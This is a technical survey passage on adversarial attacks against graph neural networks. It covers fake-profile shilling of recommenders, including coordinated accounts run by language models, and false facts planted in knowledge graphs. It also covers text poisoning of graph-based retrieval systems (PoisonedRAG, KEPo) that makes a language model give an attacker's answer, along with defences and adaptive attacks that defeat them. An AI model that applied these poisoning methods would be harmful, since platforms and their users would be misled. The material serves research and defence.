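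How much a second check helps depends on how the platform combines it with the GNN. Suppose the platform acts whenever either check flags an account, and the second check misses 30% of fraud independently of the GNN. If an attack raises the GNN's miss rate from 48% to 88%, as happened to CARE-GNN on news articles, the combined miss rate rises only from about 14% to 26%. But the platform also wrongly flags more genuine users, almost 10% if each check wrongly flags 5%. If the platform instead acts only when both checks flag an account, it wrongly flags fewer genuine users, but an attacker has to fool only one check.

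The assumption that the signals are independent is also optimistic. The Twitter detectors that Wang, Nie and colleagues attacked already use the text of posts and profile data as node features, so the GNN itself depends on some of the "other signals". An attacker who builds a convincing profile may weaken both checks at once. A platform that relies on several signals therefore needs to test its final decision against an attacker who tries to fool them all together, though its GNN doesn't have to be correct in the worst case by itself.

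## Recommender systems and knowledge graphs

The owner of a fake account on a social network wants the platform to mislabel it. On a shopping or film site, the owner usually wants the site to show a particular item to more people. The model there performs link prediction, estimating which missing edges belong in the graph, such as a customer's likely purchase. Most published attacks on recommender systems and knowledge graphs target link prediction or question answering, so the results apply only partly to node classification.

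### The user–item graph

A recommender's graph has two kinds of node, users and items. An edge joins a user to an item that the user rated, clicked on or bought. A star rating can serve as the edge's weight, while a click is either present or absent. No edge joins two users, so users with similar tastes are connected only through the items they have in common.

Recommending an item is link prediction. A site uses node classification when it labels the nodes themselves, for example by sorting users into types, assigning items to categories or flagging suspected fake reviewers. The evidence on node labels applies most directly to flagging fake reviewers, because that is much the same problem as finding fake accounts on a social network.

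Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that ranks items with a random walk. A walker starts at user $u$. At each step it jumps back to $u$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows an edge, favouring edges with higher ratings. In the long run, the share of time it spends at node $y$ is

$$p_u(y) = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y=u] + (1-\alpha)\sum_{x} \frac{r_{xy}}{\sum_z r_{xz}}\; p_u(x)$$

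where $r_{xy}$ is the rating on the edge between $x$ and $y$, or zero if they share no edge. The system recommends the items with the largest shares among those that $u$ hasn't rated.

This recommender has no trained weights. GNN recommenders such as LightGCN learn a vector for every user and item, and pass these vectors along the edges much as a GCN passes features. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, give the usual training loss. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, it is

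$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma\big(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the model's score for user $u$ and item $i$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. User $u$ has an edge to item $i$ but not to item $j$, so the loss falls as the items that people chose score higher than the rest. Each fake user adds terms to this sum. An attack on a trained recommender is therefore usually a poisoning attack, with the two-level problem that this involves.

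### How a fake profile reaches strangers

Suppose Alice has rated two films, A and B, and each has four raters including her. All ratings are equal. A walker starting at Alice reaches a film she hasn't seen in three steps, by moving to a film she rated, then to another of its raters, then to another film that person rated. None of the other raters of A or B has rated film T, so a three-step walk from Alice never ends there.

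Now a fake account rates A and T. The walker goes from Alice to A with probability 1/2, from A to the fake account (one of A's five raters) with probability 1/5, and from there to T with probability 1/2. The chance of ending at T rises from zero to 5%. Ben, a genuine rater of A, has rated ten films, including one that nobody else has rated. The walker ends at that film with probability $1/2 \times 1/5 \times 1/10 = 1\%$, so T now ranks above it.

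The attacker has not changed Alice's account or her ratings, just as an influencer attack does not modify its target. The fake account is influential because it has rated only two films, so half of the walks that reach it continue to T. A GCN likewise gives more weight to neighbours with few links.

### What 1% fake users achieved

In the experiment by Fang, Gong and colleagues, each fake user gave the promoted item the highest rating and also rated up to ten other items. An optimisation program with access to the recommender's algorithm and everyone's ratings chose the other items. The baseline chose them at random.

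The table shows the percentage of genuine users whose ten recommendations included the promoted item, averaged over ten promoted items that each had at most five ratings beforehand.

| Fake users, as % of genuine users | Amazon videos, random | Amazon videos, optimised | MovieLens, random | MovieLens, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 2.85 | 0 | 0.05 |
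| 1 | 3.17 | 5.76 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 13.23 | 17.27 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25.00 | 28.45 | 0 | 1.31 |

The Amazon data have 5,073 users, so 1% means about 51 fake accounts. With those accounts, the system recommended the item to about 290 people, up from fewer than one on average. Random profiles produced more than half of that effect, and with 5% fake users they did almost as well as optimised ones. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, random profiles had no effect.

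Fang, Gong and colleagues suggest that the Amazon data are easier to attack because they are sparser. The average Amazon user has rated fewer than ten videos, while the average MovieLens user has rated 106 films. But the same percentage of fake users also adds proportionally more ratings on Amazon. Adding 1% fake users means 51 accounts on Amazon and nine on MovieLens. With 11 ratings each, these accounts increase the total number of ratings by about 1.1% on Amazon but only 0.1% on MovieLens. The percentage of fake users is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two sites, just as a fixed number of edits is a larger change for a node with few links than for one with many.

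Fang, Gong and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise fake users from their rating patterns. It wrongly flagged a small share of genuine users and missed between 20% and 50% of the fake ones, and the attack still worked after they removed the flagged accounts. Node classification therefore affects recommendations. If a site removed two thirds of the fake users in a 3% attack, 1% would remain. According to the table, the share of Amazon users who see the item would then fall from about 17% to 6%, assuming the missed accounts are no more effective than the others. An attack that hides fake users from the classifier therefore also helps to promote the item.

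### Profiles written by language models

Newer attacks try to make fake users look more genuine. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) generates fake users with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) also imitates the non-rating data that some recommenders use.

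Nguyen and colleagues used language models to run the fake accounts. One model coordinates the group and changes its behaviour over time, so the accounts don't all act alike. On MovieLens, they attacked a matrix-factorisation recommender, which learns a vector for each user and item but doesn't pass the vectors along edges. An unpopular item appeared in the top ten recommendations for 4.0% of test users, compared with 0.18% without an attack and 1.36% with the best earlier method.

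They report that the coordinated attack also beat earlier ones on graph-based recommenders. AgentSA, one of the earlier attacks, also uses language models but has them write each profile separately. In one test against LightGCN, AgentSA raised the share of users who saw the item from 0.24% to 1.42%, while random profiles raised it to 0.5%. On a platform with a million users, 1.42% is 14,200 people.

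Across five datasets, five detectors caught 26% to 35% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 75% to 91% of AgentSA's.

The detectors' accuracy on MovieLens was only 36% to 40%. With two possible labels, reversing every verdict would have raised it to between 60% and 64%. The fake accounts evidently fit the detectors' criteria for a genuine user better than the genuine users did. A detector trained on such accounts might do much better, so the result may not last. The reported scores also imply that about half of the accounts in this test were fake. On a site with a smaller proportion of fakes, an even larger share of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

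Defenders can use language models as well. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspects with a lightweight check of users' behaviour, then uses a language model to judge whether their choices make sense given the items' titles and descriptions.

### Recommendations have no true label

The definition of worst-case correctness doesn't carry over directly to recommendations, because it requires the model to give the correct answer on every permitted graph, and a recommendation has no correct answer. An account is either fake or genuine, but a missing edge between a user and a film may mean that the user would dislike the film or has never heard of it.

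A site could instead require that an attacker can't push item $t$ into a user's top ten:

$$\hat{y}_{ut}(\tilde{G}) < \hat{y}_{u}^{(10)}(\tilde{G}) \qquad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)$$

where $\hat{y}_{u}^{(10)}$ is the tenth-highest score among the other items that the user hasn't rated. This is harder to check than a classification margin, which compares the scores of a few classes. A site may have thousands of items, and a single fake profile can change many of their scores at once.

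The requirement also has a drawback. Fifty new ratings for an obscure video may come from an attacker or from people who have just discovered it. A recommender that never reacts to that many new ratings would resist the attack but miss genuine hits, much as an over-robust classifier keeps a label the evidence no longer supports.

Evidence from live services is more limited. Fang, Gong and colleagues note that eBay and Huawei's app store have deployed graph-based recommenders, but their own tests used stored ratings. They also cite work showing that YouTube, Amazon and Google search were vulnerable to a different attack, which tampers with a real user's browsing history. That work doesn't show what fake accounts can do to a GNN, and the attack is hard to use on a large scale because it relies on a browser weakness. Nguyen and colleagues also worked offline, retraining copies of known models,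 and Bahi cautions that companies seldom deploy the GNNs at the top of public leaderboards.

### Entities, relations and types

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales). The heads and tails are entities, which form the nodes, and the relation is the type of the edge between them. Link prediction fills in missing facts. For example, a model can infer that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom from the fact above and (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom). Entity classification is node classification on a knowledge graph, such as labelling an entity as a person or a university.

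*Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017) applied R-GCN, a GCN with separate weights for each type of link, to entity classification. Its accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 95.8% across four datasets. Before training, the researchers removed the relations they had used to create the labels. In one dataset these were *employs* and *affiliation*, which would have revealed the labels.

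Robustness tests need the same precaution, because editing a relation that defines the label changes the recorded answer along with the evidence.

### How one false fact changes a type

R-GCN updates the vector $h_v$ of entity $v$ as follows:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_0 h_v + \sum_{r} \sum_{u \in N_v^r} \frac{1}{c_{v,r}}\, W_r h_u\Big)$$

Here $N_v^r$ is the set of neighbours that $v$ has under relation $r$, $W_r$ is the weight matrix for that relation, and $W_0$ is the weight matrix for the entity's own vector. A common choice for $c_{v,r}$ is the size of $N_v^r$. With this choice, the model averages over the neighbours of each relation separately and adds up the averages.

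This lets one false fact outweigh many true ones. Suppose a model labels an entity "scientist" if the total is positive and "politician" if it is negative, ignoring the entity's own vector. The entity has 20 *wrote* facts, each linking it to a scientific paper that contributes 1, so the average for *wrote* is 1. Someone adds a false *member of* fact that links the entity to a political party and contributes −1.5. Since it is the only *member of* fact, the average for that relation is −1.5, and the total falls to $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. A model that averaged all 21 neighbours would get $(20 - 1.5)/21 \approx 0.88$ and keep the right label.

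In the earlier attacks on single nodes, well-connected targets were usually harder to flip. Here the 20 papers give no protection, because the false fact uses a relation the entity didn't have before.

Deleting a fact can do similar damage. If the entity also has one true *works at* fact that contributes 1, the total with the false fact is 0.5 and the label stays correct. Deleting the *works at* fact brings the total back to −0.5, while deleting one of the 20 papers changes nothing.

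Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, tested attacks on node labels in graphs with several types of node and edge. Their attacker can't see the model or its predictions. He knows the target's true label, its own links and the raw features of the nodes around it, but not how those nodes connect to the rest of the graph. Each edit replaces one of the target's links with another of the same relation. The target therefore keeps the same number of links of every type, and a check that counts its links finds nothing unusual. (The nodes at the other ends do gain and lose links.)

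If an entity has only one fact of a given relation, replacing that fact changes all of the model's input about the entity under that relation. Gao and colleagues report success rates competitive with earlier attacks, on three datasets and against five kinds of GNN.

Node labels are also vulnerable in typed graphs, which have several types of node and edge, but the success rates measured on citation networks do not apply to them. *HGAttack* (2024) argues that attacks designed for graphs with one type of node and edge tend to underperform on typed graphs. If Nettack fails on a typed graph, it may be because the attack ignores edge types rather than because the model is robust.

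Link prediction often relies on knowledge graph embeddings, models that learn a vector for each entity and relation. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes research on their adversarial robustness as at an early stage, with most studies proposing attacks.

### Questions answered from a poisoned graph

Many newer systems retrieve the facts most relevant to a question from a knowledge graph and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Because the task is question answering, the results for node classification and link prediction do not transfer directly.

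*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a system which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. Adding a single edge between Manchester and England leads the system to answer "United Kingdom". Each fact in the chain looks plausible, and the false one does not have to mention the film.

In their experiment, the attacker knows the question but not the right answer, and can't see the system's internal workings. The attacker can only add facts, at most 20 per question, and must use entities and relations already in the graph. The table shows F1 on 1,628 questions from the WebQSP benchmark. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the system gives.

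| System | Clean graph | Random false facts | Chosen false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

As in node classification, adversarially chosen edits did much more damage than random ones. RoG lost accuracy mostly by giving wrong answers alongside right ones. The share of its answers that were right fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, but it still gave at least one right answer to 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9% before the attack.

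The systems retrieved at least one false fact for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the language models didn't always base their answers on the false facts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest that GCR lost little because a general-purpose language model chooses its final answer and can reject a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. A GCN that labels nodes has no second source of knowledge. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also found that false facts in the graph more easily misled language models that were better at reasoning over it.

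Each question in the experiment came with its own piece of Freebase, a large knowledge graph. These pieces contained about 4,200 facts on average, so twenty false facts made up only about 0.5% of a piece, but they were always close to the question's subject. The results are therefore comparable to those of a local attack and don't show how much damage the same number of false facts would do across all questions at once.

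### Open editing and automatic extraction

False facts can enter a knowledge graph through open editing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that users can edit Wikidata, but that many such graphs require additional permissions to change or delete existing facts, so they allow their attacker only to add facts. Curated graphs also contain errors, because programs that extract facts from text misread sentences or confuse entities with similar names. The reliability argument therefore applies even to a graph that outsiders can't edit.

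Automatic extraction also gives attackers an indirect route. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), the attacker can change a small part of a trusted source such as Wikipedia but has no access to the graph that a program builds from it. The perturbation set is then

$$\Phi(G) = \big\{\, \mathrm{extract}(\tilde{D}) \;:\; \mathrm{dist}(D, \tilde{D}) \le \Delta \,\big\}$$

where $D$ is the original collection of documents and $\tilde{D}$ the altered one. The budget limits changes to the text, while the extraction program determines how many edges change. One altered sentence might add several facts or none, so a guarantee that covers ten edges says little about ten sentences.

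Extraction can also stop an attack. In *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants text that a system will later collect from the web. PoisonedRAG is an earlier attack designed for systems that retrieve plain-text passages. GraphRAG builds a graph from the text. Its local search ranks individual entities and relations, while its global search ranks summaries of groups of related entities. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer, as a percentage averaged over three datasets.

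| Attack | Plain text | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 40.1 | 10.7 |
| KEPo | 79.8 | 72.2 | 31.7 |

PoisonedRAG's text often produced facts with few connections to the rest of the graph, so the system rarely retrieved them. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) also found that ordinary text poisoning was less effective against GraphRAG. KEPo regained much of the lost effectiveness by presenting the false claim as the latest development of a true fact, which connects it to the genuine part of the graph. Testing GraphRAG with only the older attack would have greatly overstated its robustness. Global search was still more robust, probably because a short planted text has little effect on the summary of a large group.

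Attacks succeeded less often on a specialised collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building rules from both text passages and an extracted graph. Five false passages per question made it give the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions. Attacking the graph worked for 22, contrary to the thesis's prediction that the graph would be the easier target. An answer that also contained the correct value didn't count as a success, so these figures are not directly comparable with KEPo's.

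The graph also made it harder to keep out unapproved documents. One defence withheld passages from any document not on an approved list. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the language model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record their source document. An administrator who discovers a planted document may therefore have to rebuild the graph as well as delete the document.

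Another defence checked each answer against its cited evidence. Under attack, every configuration with this check refused to answer 69% to 80% of the questions. Accuracy on clean documents also fell sharply in some of these configurations, by up to 74 percentage points. Counting only successful attacks would have made this defence look much better than it was.

All of these experiments tested what a false fact can do once it is in the graph, using copies of graphs or documents that the researchers controlled. They don't measure how often attackers manage to plant one in a live system, or how long it would survive on Wikidata, where other editors can remove it.

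## Defences and how their robustness is measured

Most of the GNNs attacked so far had no special protection against false edges, though researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, classified 49 defences and attacked seven of the most popular. The seven looked much less robust once the attacker took the defence into account. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker tried to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

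### How the defences work

Some defences clean the graph before the GNN uses it. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes, because early attacks tended to add such links. It measures similarity by

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|}$$

where $S_u$ is the set of features of node $u$. Two papers with ten words each, two of them shared, have a similarity of $2/18 \approx 0.11$. If that is below a chosen threshold, the link goes. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network, at every layer.

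SVD-GCN cleans the graph without looking at features. It writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^{\top} \qquad \text{with } \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

and keeps only the few with the largest strengths $\sigma_k$. This is a low-rank approximation. Suppose a popular account has 100 friends who have no other friends, and elsewhere two accounts are friends only with each other. The popular account's links form two patterns of strength 10, and the separate friendship forms two of strength 1. If SVD-GCN keeps two patterns, all 100 links survive and the friendship disappears. A false link between two friendless strangers would disappear in the same way. The defence relies on the observation that Nettack's edits mostly affect the weaker patterns.

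ProGNN learns a corrected graph $S$ together with the GNN's weights, alternating between the two. It chooses $S$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S, X)\big) + \beta\,\lVert S - A\rVert^2 + \text{penalties}$$

The second term keeps $S$ close to the input graph. The penalties favour sparse, low-rank graphs that link similar nodes.

Other defences leave the graph unchanged and replace the GNN's average with a statistic that is harder to distort. In the one-layer averaging example, two false links were enough to flip the fake target's label. The median of the same five scores (0.5, 1, 1, −2 and −2) is 0.5, so a model using the median still labels the target correctly. A third false link lowers the median to −0.75. If the target has 30 friends who score 1, the attacker needs 31 edits to flip the median, compared with 16 for the average. Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth approximation of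 the median so that gradient descent still works.

The last two of the seven are Robust GCN and GRAND. Robust GCN (unrelated to R-GCN, the model for graphs with typed links) represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to features with a high variance. GRAND trains on several copies of the data with random features deleted, and penalises the model if its predictions differ between copies.

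### Scoring a model against the graph-blind baseline

A model's accuracy under attack depends on the budget, so two models can swap places when the budget changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore attacked each model with many budgets and recorded the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved at each one. This gives a curve $c(b)$, where $b$ is the budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they summarised the curve as

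$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a graph-blind neural network, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the GNN's accuracy falls to that level. Beyond $b_0$, discarding the edges would give better accuracy, so further losses don't affect the score. After rescaling, a score of 0 means the GNN is no better than the graph-blind network, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

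For example, suppose the graph-blind baseline has an accuracy of 60%. One GNN's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% with no attack to 60% at a budget of 4%. Before rescaling, its score is $\tfrac12 \times 20 \times 4 = 40$. Another GNN's accuracy falls in a straight line from 76% to 60% at a budget of 6%, for a score of $\tfrac12 \times 16 \times 6 = 48$. At a budget of 1% the first GNN is more accurate, at 75% against 73.3%, but the second has the higher score because it beats the baseline up to a larger budget. A defence can't get a high score simply by ignoring the graph, because it would then only match the baseline.

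### Why a fixed attack misleads

Researchers usually tested defences with non-adaptive attacks. They computed harmful graph edits against an ordinary GCN, then ran the defended model on the edited graph. This shows whether the defence stops edits designed for a different model.

SVD-GCN looks good in such a test. Nettack doesn't know about the low-rank step and spends much of its budget on links that this step filters out. An attacker who knows about the step could follow the gradient through it, but the patterns shift so much after small edits that the gradient is unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around this by replacing the step, during the attack only, with

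$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation and $\delta A$ contains the attacker's edits. The table $W$ estimates how much of each edit will survive, and $\circ$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The gradient of this version is stable and points to edits that get through the filter. The final test still used the complete defence.

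Links to well-connected nodes pass through the filter most easily. In the example with the popular account, a new account that befriends it adds one more link to a strong pattern, and the filter preserves the link in full. The attack exploited this weakness on Cora-ML, where its edits involved nodes with about 20 links on average, compared with two in attacks on a GCN. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges after training, and to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% before training. Random guessing among the seven classes would give 14%.

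The table shows RAUC scores on Cora-ML for attacks on the whole graph. Each model is tested on graphs altered to attack the GCN and on graphs altered to attack the model itself.

| Model | Poisoning, attack on GCN | Poisoning, attack on the model | Evasion, attack on GCN | Evasion, attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
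| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Robust GCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every defence scores higher than the GCN under the attack computed on the GCN. When the attack is computed separately for each model, only Soft-Median-GDC still scores clearly higher, and only for evasion. GNNGuard drops from among the best in the first kind of test to near the bottom in the second.

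Across all settings on Cora-ML, including attacks on single nodes, adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40% on average. The 40% is a relative fall in the score, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. Results on Citeseer were similar overall, although GRAND was more robust there.

The comparison was fair to the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence in a category. Many were fragile with their original settings, so the researchers retuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness. The other 42 defences remain untested in this way, and the seven didn't include adversarial training.

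An attack that breaks one defence may do little to another model. On the graphs that broke SVD-GCN, the GCN scored 0.51, compared with 0.12 and 0.21 under attacks designed for the GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

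### What it takes to adapt an attack

The first working adaptive attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to build, since the attacker only has to choose links that pass the similarity test. The first on SVD-GCN took three days.

ProGNN was harder to attack. Edits computed on one trained copy worked only if the next copy started training from the same random seed. The edits were overfitted to one copy, so their failure on others was not evidence of robustness. The researchers therefore trained several copies and used a randomly chosen one at each step of the attack. They also had to drop a computationally demanding penalty from these copies and start the search from edits that worked against a GCN.

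An attack designed for a specific defence can still be too weak to show how vulnerable that defence is. When SVD-GCN was proposed, it was tested against an adaptive attack that did much less damage than the later one. Geisler and colleagues had also attacked Soft-Median-GDC directly, but Mujkanovic and colleagues still lowered its measured robustness.

### From projected gradients to PR-BCD

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a weak search makes any model look more robust than it is. Nettack and Metattack choose one edit at a time and never undo one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) optimizes all edits together. It gives every pair of nodes a number $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair. At each step it moves these numbers in the direction that increases the model's loss, then reduces them (the projection) if the expected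 number of flips exceeds the budget. Finally, it samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful one within the budget.

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the same procedure to Metattack's meta-gradient. They call the result Meta-PGD, and it was often stronger than Metattack.

Ordinary PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, and OGB-arXiv has some 14 billion pairs. Geisler and colleagues therefore developed PR-BCD, short for projected randomised block coordinate descent. As *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* describes it, the attack repeats three steps:

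1. Pick a random block of node pairs and ignore all others.
2. Update the flip probabilities in the block by following the gradient.
3. Project them back onto the budget, then replace at least the less promising half of the block with new random pairs.

Memory use now depends on the size of the block. A typical block of 500,000 pairs covers about an eighth of the node pairs in Cora-ML, but even three million pairs cover only 0.02% of those in OGB-arXiv. LR-BCD, a variant from the same paper, also enforces a local budget for each node. It goes through the proposed edits from most to least promising and accepts each only as far as the global budget and the local budgets of both its nodes allow.

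### What a better search finds

PR-BCD still relies on gradients, which can give a wrong estimate of the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. Gradients also treat each edit separately, although two edits together can have the opposite effect from each alone. *EvA* instead uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,024 random sets of edits and runs the model on each altered graph. The sets that lower accuracy the most become parents. Each new set combines parts of two parents, with a few random changes concentrated on nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The process repeats for 500 rounds.

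The attack needs only the model's predictions, so it can be used against any defence without being redesigned. But in the standard configuration, it queries the model on about half a million altered graphs, far more than an outsider could submit to a live platform.

*EvA* reports an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack. The 11% appears to mean percentage points, judging by the gaps in the paper's tables, which give accuracy in percent. The next table shows a GCN's accuracy on nodes absent during training, with an attack budget of 10% of the links attached to the test nodes.

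| Graph | PR-BCD | EvA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 58.5 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| Citeseer | 74.3 | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| Pubmed | 55.5 | 42.9 | 12.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of objective. On Cora-ML, where the clean accuracy was 81.1%, a basic genetic search that maximised the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 76.9%. Minimising accuracy directly lowered it to 48.3%, and adding the better random changes lowered it to 42.0%. A gradient attack can't use accuracy as its objective, because accuracy doesn't change until a predicted label flips.

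EvA's lead over PR-BCD varies with the dataset and budget. It was under two points on Cora-ML with a 1% budget, and about two points on a graph of Amazon computer products with a 10% budget. On OGB-arXiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD was slightly stronger at first, lowering accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9% for EvA. When EvA instead divided the test nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time, accuracy fell to 61.1%. The same change also strengthened PR-BCD, but not enough to overtake EvA.

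*EvA* describes its attack as consistently better than LR-BCD when each node has a local budget, but its table for Pubmed shows an exception. At a budget of 15%, LR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 56.8%, while the local version of EvA lowered it only to 61.0%. The local version of EvA was stronger on Cora-ML and Citeseer.

In attacks on single nodes of Cora-ML, PR-BCD did better than EvA when only one edit was allowed. With up to ten edits, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA failed on two. This fits the explanation that gradients don't capture the combined effects of several edits, which don't arise when there is only one.

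### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training uses attacks to improve the model. Instead of minimising the loss on the clean graph, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted graph:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}, v),\, c_v\big)$$

The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. (In poisoning the order is reversed, because the attacker alters the graph before the model is trained on it.) Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large graph, so each training step attacks the current model and then updates the weights on the altered graph. The model therefore learns to resist the graphs that the attack found, which may not be the worst ones.

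Adversarial training has long been one of the few effective defences for image classifiers. Early work on graphs also reported gains from it, but these turned out to have a different cause.

### The memorisation problem

The trivial defence for transductive learning, storing the clean graph, also undermines adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* proves that this defence, applied to the most accurate model, is an optimal solution to the min–max problem. Solving that problem therefore doesn't show whether a model resists edits to the graph or ignores them.

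Real training can arrive at almost the same solution through self-training. A first model labels the unlabelled nodes, and a second model then trains on those guesses as if they were true. This adds the term

$$\sum_{v \notin V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}, v),\, f_{\theta'}(G, v)\big)$$

to the inner sum, where $f_{\theta'}$ is the first model. Its guesses come from the clean graph $G$. Suppose it labels an unchecked account as fake. The second model learns that an account with exactly these features is fake, and the test then asks about the same account. The attacker can change the account's links as much as he likes, because the model has already learned the answer for those features.

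On Cora, most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training came from self-training. Adversarial training without self-training could make a GCN less robust, and combining the two was only slightly better than self-training alone.

A more flexible model shows the problem more clearly. GPRGNN first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features and then mixes them over the graph:

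$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

In GPRGNN, the trainable weight $\gamma_k$ is applied to scores that have been averaged over neighbours $k$ times. If only $\gamma_0$ is non-zero, the edges have no effect. After self-training combined with adversarial training against a very strong attack, GPRGNN kept almost constant accuracy on Cora however many edges the attacker changed. It had learned to ignore the edges and reproduce the labels predicted by the first model in self-training. This would not help classify nodes added after training, such as newly opened accounts.

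The remedy is to test in the inductive setting, on nodes that were absent during training.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

Adversarial training still helped a good deal under this stricter test. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after a PR-BCD attack, averaged over three random splits, with a budget equal to 25% of the number of links of the test nodes. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science.

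| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 38.0 | 83.5 → 46.6 | 82.5 → 69.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 → 38.0 | 74.2 → 45.9 | 72.6 → 64.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 → 39.3 | 78.8 → 42.7 | 80.4 → 68.8 |
| WikiCS | 75.1 → 30.2 | 72.8 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 54.1 |

Clean accuracy hardly fell. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to edge edits among their seven defences, in contrast to results with images. The gain in robustness was small on WikiCS, where GPRGNN was already fairly robust without special training.

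Robustness depends on the architecture as well as the training. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy under the same attack by only about six points. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* attributes this small gain to the GCN's fixed averaging, which limits how well it can adjust to false links. GPRGNN, by contrast, can change how much it relies on near and distant neighbours.

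These tests were adaptive, because PR-BCD followed the gradients of the trained model itself. But the model had trained on graphs produced by the same attack, so *EvA* gives a more independent check. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML with a budget of 10%.

| Model | Training | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| GCN | Against PR-BCD | 64.1 | 49.1 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 57.9 | 42.2 |
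| GPRGNN | Against LR-BCD | 66.9 | 56.6 |

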